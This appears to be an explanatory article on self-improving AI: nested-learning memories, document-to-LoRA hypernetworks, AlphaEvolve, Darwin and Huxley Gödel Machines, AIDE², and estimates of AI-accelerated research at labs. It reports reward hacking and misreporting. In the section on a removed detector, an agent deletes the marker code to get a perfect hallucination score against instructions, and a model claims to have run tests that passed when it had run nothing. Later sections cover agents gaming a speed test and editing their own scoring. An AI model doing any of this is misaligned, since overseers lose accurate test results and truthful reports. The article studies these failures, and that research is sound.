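$$0.5\times(0.9-0.1) - 0.1\times(0.5-2) = 0.55.$$

It has grown by 10%, and so has the memory that produces the value. If the same token appears again, the value is 4.4 and, with the other quantities unchanged, the memories grow by 14%. When each update makes the next one larger, the network can become unstable.

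The memory blocks after the self-modifying part hold more information but follow a simpler rule. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 2,000. If new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still contain it.

Ordinary pretraining with AdamW is the outer loop. It learns the initial state of every memory, much as MAML learns starting weights, and these initial states also shape how the memories will change. People chose the form of the update, and it stays fixed.

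### Hope's results

The researchers trained Hope and its competitors from scratch at two sizes. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text, Hope averaged 58.0% on eight tests of language and common sense. Titans, an earlier network with a memory that learns during use, averaged 56.8%, and a transformer averaged 53.4%. The differences were smaller with 760 million weights. The value memory seems to matter most. The average fell from 58.1% to 55.1% when the researchers stopped this memory from changing during reading, and to 57.3% when they removed the blocks with different speeds.

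Hope was much worse than a transformer at retrieving exact details from a text with many similar entries. In 16,000 tokens of text, Hope found 14.8% of the details and the transformer found 61.4%. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, while Hope compresses the text into a fixed-size memory. But Hope scored 100% on tests that require keeping track of a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, where transformers often fail completely. Irie and colleagues' matrix also scored 100%, but it has to process its training text one token at a time. Hope can process many tokens in parallel, which makes larger models practical.

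The tests of learning over time mostly used a different system. The researchers took Llama 3 models with up to eight billion weights, let some of their layers update at different speeds, and trained them further on 15 billion tokens. These models learned new categories one after another more accurately than several established methods did. In another test, a model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. It lost most of what it had learned when it used ordinary in-context learning, but with three extra levels of memory it did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. The Llama models kept ordinary attention in place of Hope's self-modifying part, so their results support only the use of several speeds. The paper says that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general.

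### What outsiders have reproduced

Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* describes Hope as a proof of concept, and Google has not released Hope's code or weights. An independent developer, smallhours19, built a version, described in *HOPE*, with 30.6 million weights, about a fortieth of the size of Google's largest. It trains in seven hours on one graphics card. It can recall facts from earlier in a text, and its predictions get only slightly worse on texts four times longer than those in training. The developer had to add several stabilizing measures that aren't in the paper.

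Peng and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used Hope's self-modifying part to process images. The original update was unstable, so they limited the size of each step and proved that this keeps the memories from growing out of control. With this change, and without the multi-speed blocks, the network was competitive with other designs at classifying images, detecting objects and outlining them. So the self-modifying mechanism works outside Google with extra controls, but neither project tests Google's results for language models with 1.3 billion weights.

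Hope is an example of test-time training, in which a model updates some of its weights on the text it is currently processing. Tandon and colleagues' models, described with MAML, also do this. Developers have to prepare such models during pretraining, but *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds the ability to models that are already public. At each position in the text, the method trains some of the weights to predict the model's internal representation of the next position. This raised scores on questions about long documents by 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 points for Mistral-7B, without harming general knowledge.

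### Turning a document into a weight change

A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, can replace SEAL's half-minute of fine-tuning with a single forward pass. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used one to produce small additional layers from a written description of a task. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced Text-to-LoRA, which turns a task description into a LoRA, the small addition to a model's weights used in fine-tuning.

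Text-to-LoRA learned from collections of tasks with correct answers. For its successor, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, used the language model as its own teacher. The teacher reads a document $c$ and a question $x$, and produces an answer $y$. The student is the same model without the document but with the LoRA that the hypernetwork $H_\phi$ made from it. The outer loop adjusts the hypernetwork's weights $\phi$ to minimize

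$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_{\theta+H_\phi(c)}(y\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

averaged over many documents and questions. The loss is zero when the student answers exactly as if it had the document in front of it. After meta-training, the language model's original weights $\theta$ remain frozen, and the hypernetwork converts a new document in less than a second. This is similar to TabPFN, which also moves the work of learning into meta-training.

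On the passages that SEAL used, a model with a generated LoRA reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt. Charakorn and colleagues also hid a four-digit number in long texts. Their hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but it stored the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times what the language model can read. The hypernetwork splits a text into chunks, makes a LoRA for each and joins the LoRAs.

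Later hypernetworks use larger models and different ways of reading the document. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) produces the changes for all layers jointly, whereas Doc-to-LoRA handles each layer separately. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) made LoRAs for a model with 284 billion weights, while the largest model in earlier work had 14 billion. They first trained the hypernetwork on small models, which takes much less compute, and then replaced only its first and last layers to fit the large one. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the large model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with the LoRA and 63.4% without it. However, the test supplied the correct preceding tokens for every prediction, so mistakes could not build up as they might when the model writes a whole answer.

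A model that learns continually would need to combine many such changes. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that storing one LoRA per document becomes impractical when documents keep arriving. They merge the hypernetwork's internal representations of several documents and turn the result into a single LoRA of fixed size. This worked better than merging finished LoRAs.

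Agents often paste written instructions for a skill into their prompt at every step. *LatentSkill* (2026) turns these instructions into weights instead, and Devine and colleagues report that this gave better results than keeping them in the prompt. *Parametric Skills* (2026) does something similar for software engineering.

In all these systems, the hypernetwork stays fixed after meta-training, so it handles the thousandth document no better than the first. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork repeatedly while an agent works. A supervisor still has to notice what went wrong and comment on the agent's behaviour in ordinary language. The hypernetwork then turns each comment into a change to the agent's weights, and the agent continues with the new weights.

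## Programs that rewrite learning code: AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Software can also change how it learns by rewriting code instead of weights. Code determines how a system searches, what it remembers and how it trains, so a program that edits code can change parts of the learning process that a learned optimizer doesn't. In the main systems of 2025 and 2026, a language model proposes edits and the system uses a test to choose which ones to keep. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, can improve almost any program whose results a computer can score. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code.

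### The Gödel machine: proof before change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, explains how a program could prove that a rewrite of its own code is useful before making it. The Gödel machine starts with two parts. One deals with the environment, for instance by ordinary reinforcement learning. The other generates possible rewrites along with proofs about them. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the goal, which is typically the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life:

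$$u=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\Bigr].$$

Here $t$ is the present, $T$ is the end of the machine's lifetime and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$. The machine applies a rewrite once it has proved that doing so now gives a higher $u$ than leaving the code unchanged.

The value of leaving the code unchanged includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose one rewrite would add 10 units of reward, but the machine would soon find another that adds 15 if it kept searching, and the delay would lose 2 units. Waiting is then worth 13 units. If the axioms are true, there is no proof that the first rewrite is the better choice, so the machine keeps searching.

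Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. It cannot prove some improvements even in principle because, as Kurt Gödel showed, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Proving others would take more time or memory than the machine has.

In practice, nobody can prove that a change to an agent built on a language model will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on what its language model learned in training, which nobody can write down as axioms. Later systems therefore try a change and measure the result. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this as relaxing proof to "empirical validation". But test scores are noisy and cover only some tasks,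 so these systems can keep changes that don't help.

### Program search before language models

Neural architecture search, which became popular around 2016, automates the design of a network's architecture, but people still write the training algorithm. An outer loop proposes the network's layers and the connections between them, trains the network, and uses its validation accuracy to make better proposals.

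In 2020 Google researchers extended the search to the algorithm itself. Their system, AutoML-Zero, started from empty programs, evolved them using basic mathematical operations, and rediscovered gradient descent for small neural networks. A similar search led to the optimizer Lion in 2023. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes both as direct searches over programs that implement learning algorithms and update rules.

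Leaving out weight decay, one step of Lion is

$$c = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g,\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(c),\qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $m$ its running average and $\eta$ the step size. Lion saves memory by keeping one average per weight where Adam keeps two. It also moves every weight by exactly $\eta$. A weight whose gradient alternates between 1 and −1, which Adam would barely move, therefore goes back and forth by the full amount.

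AutoML-Zero and the search for Lion changed programs at random, and most random changes to a program break it. A language model can propose changes that usually run and that draw on what programmers already know.

### AlphaEvolve

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any solution. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

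1. Select some of the better programs from an archive and put them in a prompt.
2. Have a language model write a changed version.
3. Run the new version and score it with the evaluator.
4. Add it to the archive if it does well, so that later prompts can build on it.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. A search that kept only the best program could get stuck on one approach. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve therefore maintains variety, for example by evolving separate populations or keeping good programs of different lengths and complexity.

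When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it reported that the system had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications used in training its Gemini models. This made the operation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a new scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

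Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so faster training of Gemini could in principle lead to a better AlphaEvolve. But even ten 1% savings in a row would shorten training by less than 10%, and a shorter training run does not by itself make the next model better at writing code.

Later users applied AlphaEvolve to mathematics, where it found new constructions and helped researchers prove that certain optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Others used it to make Google's chips compute faster on encrypted data. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that uses the same method outside Google, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

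People still do much of the work of defining the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Within a run, AlphaEvolve improves the programs in its archive but not its own way of searching. Later proposals start from better programs, but the same language model writes them and the same procedure selects them.

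### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that edit themselves. Each agent consists of a frozen language model and a scaffold, the code, prompts and tools that let the model read files, run commands and change code. The agent can edit its scaffold but not the model. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent and repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Select a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
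2. Have a language model read the parent's failed attempts at programming tasks and suggest one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make this change in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The chance of selecting an agent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to select the weaker agent. This lets it explore changes that pay off only after further changes.

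SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The table compares the full system with versions that lack one of its parts.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
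| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference, because without it one bad change hampers every later one. Self-modification accounts for 11 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. The other 19 appeared even when the original agent made every change.

The Polyglot scores in the table come from only 50 tasks, so the ten-point gap between the full system and the fixed editor is five tasks. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% on those 50 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%.

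The improvements resemble changes a human engineer might try. The agents learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a language model pick the best attempt. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the language model in both the starting agent and the best agent the system had found. The results depended heavily on the benchmark.

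| Benchmark | New language model | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret all four results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. This is convincing for SWE-bench, but the Polyglot gains are too small to mean much. The Polyglot agent had evolved using o3-mini, and its changes may have mainly compensated for that model's weaknesses. Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, while the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

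### An agent that removed its own detector

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would stop inventing tool results. When the input was very long, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold attach special markers to every genuine tool use. A marker in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a tool instead of using it.

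One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that attached the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then found nothing, even though the model could still invent results. Another agent scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing invented tool results from the text. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that such gaming was more common when the agents could see it.

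The Gödel machine's proof requirement would not have prevented this. If the goal is a high score from the detector, a proof that deleting the markers is a useful rewrite would be correct.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that better programming agents are also better at improving themselves, since self-improvement is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often false. An agent's benchmark score poorly predicted how good its descendants would become.

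They therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is the share of tests that the whole clade has passed:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}.$$

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) by pooling its test results with those of its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 12 and 15 of 60. Agent B passes only 24, but its children pass 30 and 33. The estimate is 57/180, or 32%, for A and 87/180, or 48%, for B, so the system will usually modify B next, even though A itself passes more tests. It also decides separately when to create a new agent and when to test an existing one further, so it wastes less computation on agents that fail early.

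This estimate correlated with the later success of descendants at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot, while the measures that earlier systems use reached at most 0.44. The best agent solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with at most 53.3% for earlier systems, and the search used 2.38 times less processor time than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Wang and colleagues evolved this agent with the small model GPT-5 mini. With GPT-5, it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on another set of tasks.

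Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The real system can only estimate CMP. Children inherit their parent's code, so a clade can also do well because its ancestor was a good starting point rather than because that ancestor was good at making changes.

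### Separating a better editor from a better starting point

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, explain why this is hard to tell from an ordinary run. The system and its improver, the part that proposes changes, develop together. Gains may shrink even while the improver gets better, because little room for improvement remains. They may also grow while the improver stays the same, because it has reached a program that is easier to improve.

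Researchers can isolate the improver's effect with what Chen and colleagues call a swap test. They give an earlier and a later improver identical copies of a starting system and the same budget, then compare the results on tasks not used in the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control with a fixed editor shows that letting the editor change helps over a whole run, but it doesn't isolate the improver's effect, because the two runs soon contain different agents to edit.

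Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, published up to October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four reported a swap test with matched budgets. The later improver did better in three of these, and the fourth had mixed results. In one of the three, on a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2 from the same start, about one and a half times as much. That is good evidence of one round of recursion, but researchers would have to repeat the test over several rounds to show that such gains compound.

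Chance alone can also make a system appear to improve. Suppose a program scores its starting agent and then 99 proposals, none of which is really better, and keeps each one that sets a new record. If the scores differ only by independent random errors, the second score has a one in two chance of being a record, the third a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

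$$\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{100}\approx 4.2 .$$

### AIDE²: a research agent that rewrites research agents

The company Weco AI presented AIDE² in September 2026. Its inner loop is an agent that improves code for AI research tasks, such as training a model to a higher accuracy. The outer loop rewrites this agent. Srikanth and colleagues gave every version of the agent the same dollar budget, so no version could get a better grade by spending more. They graded each version's solutions on data it could not see.

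In the eight-day main run, AIDE² made 99 proposals and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four proposals, so the three runs averaged 4.3 accepted changes, about what chance would produce if no proposal helped. The chance estimate is rough because real errors are not fully independent, but it suggests that the number of accepted changes is only weak evidence of progress.

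Srikanth and colleagues have better evidence from four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather forecasting task, although the selection tasks included nothing from that field. But the version accepted at step 47 beat the final one on two of the four, so the later changes did not help everywhere.

The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent switches between five strategies and reads a short summary instead, which makes its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. Some of the new code is useless. For example, a rule meant to avoid selecting solutions that had scored well by luck never changed the agent's choice.

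The agents also became less prone to gaming their measure, although the outer loop did not select for this. Srikanth and colleagues had them speed up small programs for graphics chips, then checked whether the gains held up in real training runs. The share of cases in which an agent gamed the speed test fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent gamed the test in just three fewer cases than the human-built one. The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring script that had crashed whenever a single test case failed. The fix helped, but it shows that an agent's edits could affect its own evaluation.

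The human-built agent proposed all the changes in the main run, so that run could not speed up through a better proposer. To test whether a better proposer would help, Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test". The agent from step 47 drove the outer loop in three runs and the human-built agent drove it in three others, all starting from the same agent. After 50 steps, the average grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Runs driven by the step-47 agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. They say enough runs for a clear answer would be too expensive.

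### A-Evolve-Training and DiscoGen

A team at Amazon used a similar loop to train a model with 30 billion weights. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes four rounds, each with eight agents that changed the training code and data, ran the training and wrote up the results. Another agent then revised the search policy, a document setting out what the next eight agents should try. Every round started from the same base model and code, so only the search policy carried over.

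| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87. In the third round, the agents found ways to raise the internal score that hardly affected the leaderboard score. The system detected this and directed the next agents to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. The fourth round found such changes. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about how to search, although people had written the rule that the leaderboard takes priority.

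Gains shrank from 0.02 on the leaderboard in each of the first two rounds to 0.01 in each of the last two. The search did not necessarily get worse, since gains are harder to find near the top. The experiment was run only once, and the final score is not a fully independent test because the system used leaderboard results to guide its search.

DiscoGen, the generator of research problems described with DiscoRL, addresses the shortage of tasks for this kind of work. Goldie and colleagues list earlier collections with only 7 to 75 tasks, too few to improve an agent without overfitting. DiscoGen gets its large numbers by combining parts. With $m$ pieces of an algorithm that the agent may rewrite, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the surrounding code, one area of machine learning gives

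$$N = 6\,b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1)$$

tasks. The 6 comes from three ways of scoring and two ways of starting, and the last factor counts the ways to assign datasets to development, testing or neither. Even three pieces, four datasets and one version of the code give $6\times7\times50 = 2{,}100$ tasks. DiscoGen creates the test part of a task only after the agent has finished, which reduces the risk of the agent seeing it.

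This allows three nested loops, in which an algorithm trains a model, an agent improves the algorithm, and a third loop improves the agent. The prompt-tuning experiment by Goldie and colleagues belongs to the third loop, but it does not show that a better agent speeds up the next round of tuning.

### Fixed models and fixed evaluators

In most of these systems, the language model and the evaluator never change. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes its own recursion as "intentionally bounded" because it revises how an agent manages its memory while the model, the agent that proposes revisions and the test for accepting them stay the same. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also edit the procedure for generating their modifications, which people wrote in the original system.

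A fixed model may limit how far such a search can go. Cheong and colleagues argue that as solutions improve, further progress requires increasingly precise changes, which the same model may be unable to supply. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the best agent's score on SWE-bench from 50.0% to 59.5% without further search. However, the newer model scored only 19.0% in the original scaffold, so the search had produced gains that the better model did not provide by itself.

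The evaluator can change too. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reports that the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent, and the reviewer gives feedback before the full test. Scores can rise just because the reviewer has become more lenient, so the system checks each new reviewer against fixed objective results or human labels. Chen and colleagues found 14 studies in which a system changed its own evaluator or tests, and eight of these reported no such fixed reference.

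ThetaEvolve addresses the objection about the model by training it during the search. According to Cheong and colleagues, the system runs a search like AlphaEvolve's but also applies reinforcement learning to the proposing model after each batch of proposals, so the model can get better at improving programs. People still chose the training method, and when Cheong and colleagues let a model choose its own training text and hyperparameters in SEAL, the model did not surpass the best human template.

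Between searches, companies can also improve the model that proposes code changes. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax had its M2.7 model rewrite an internal programming scaffold over 100 rounds without human help. The model also helps run and debug its own training, while researchers set the goals and decide what to do next.

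## AI models doing AI research at the laboratories

The companies that build the largest AI models use them to help build the next ones, so a laboratory's development process can be treated as an outer loop. The inner loop trains one model. In the outer loop, staff change the architecture, data and training code, check whether the new model is better, and start again. People choose what to try by reading the results, not by computing a meta-gradient, and models now do a growing part of the work.

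In a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI describes a possible feedback loop in which clever ideas make models better, and better models are better at finding clever ideas. Whether this happens fast enough to matter depends on how much of the research the models do and how much their work speeds up research overall.

### Anthropic's figures

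*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's May 2026 claim that its Claude models had written 80% of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into its software. Anthropic reported in its October securities filing that the share was above 90% in September. These percentages don't show who decided what the code should do, and they give little indication of how much faster research goes.

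The amount of code is slightly more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied several standard economic models to this number. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, if each line was as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with these assumptions.

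The estimated gain in research output depends heavily on how code is assumed to contribute to it. Suppose coding once took half of a researcher's time, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. A reader points out in a discussion of Kwa's note that even instant coding would then only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. So an eightfold increase in code means that researchers now write more code per project. If output instead grows with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output. If most of the extra code is of little use, the gain is much smaller.

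In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much research and development its models perform. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, a model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's own models rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages.

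Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The rise may exaggerate how much the model improved, because a modest improvement can move many tasks from AL3 to AL4. The index also depends on Claude's judgement of its own role. The tasks Claude leads may also matter less to the next model than those people lead.

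### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study the speed-up. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, a small team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

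The main public evidence is faster growth in the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI. The AECI combines benchmark scores into a single number, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when the data includes other companies' models. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company had not released.

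The trend alone doesn't show why it sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Employees reported far larger effects in informal Slack polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

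Outsiders can't check most of the case because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had seen, for example, records of algorithmic efficiency and internal analyses of what might slow progress. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

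KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The larger problem is that readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR says its estimate could be too high, partly because the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data.

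### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well its models predict unseen code from the company's own codebase after pretraining, before any further training. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

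Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

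AI probably caused only a small part of the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied two years of human research at once, which would produce the same bend in the curve. The comment relies on public remarks and outside estimates, but it fits OpenAI's explanation.

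The loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic compared it with the AECI for several OpenAI models, in figures reported by IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores well below o1 and o3, whose lead comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A loss that falls seven times faster therefore doesn't mean that abilities grow seven times faster. Capability indexes show no matching break in OpenAI's trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, but this is still a hypothesis.

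### Why a tenfold speed-up can shrink to less than fourfold

Employees who work 12 times faster and a company that progresses twice as fast are compatible if some of the work hasn't sped up. Suppose a share $p$ of the work runs $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. If models speed up 80 days of a 100-day project tenfold, those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 5 times. A twelvefold gain would only double the overall speed if it applied to about 55% of the work.

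Extending AI to more of the work can therefore help more than making the models faster. In the example, raising the speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold shortens the project to 24 days, while keeping it at tenfold but applying it to 90 days of work instead of 80 shortens the project to 19.

The formula assumes the mix of work stays the same. Researchers could replace slow work with fast work, for instance by analysing small experiments more thoroughly and running fewer large ones. They may also run into new delays, for instance if there is more code than people can review.

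### When gains compound

Amdahl's law limits how fast a laboratory can go with a given amount of help. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how the gains change from one generation of models to the next. Let the first round bring a gain of $g$ and each later round $r$ times the gain of the one before. After $n$ rounds, the total is

$$G_n = g\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}).$$

| Ratio $r$ | First three gains | Total after 10 rounds | What happens next |
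|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 19.98 | The total never passes 20 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 100 | It grows by 10 each round |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4 | 260 | It grows faster and faster |

A better model raises the ratio $r$ by finding more or better ideas. The ratio falls when the easy ideas run out or when testing the next one takes more compute. Progress per year also speeds up if each round brings the same gain but rounds get shorter. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes this wait and objects that nobody outside the company can verify it. The wait delays each model's contribution but doesn't change its size.

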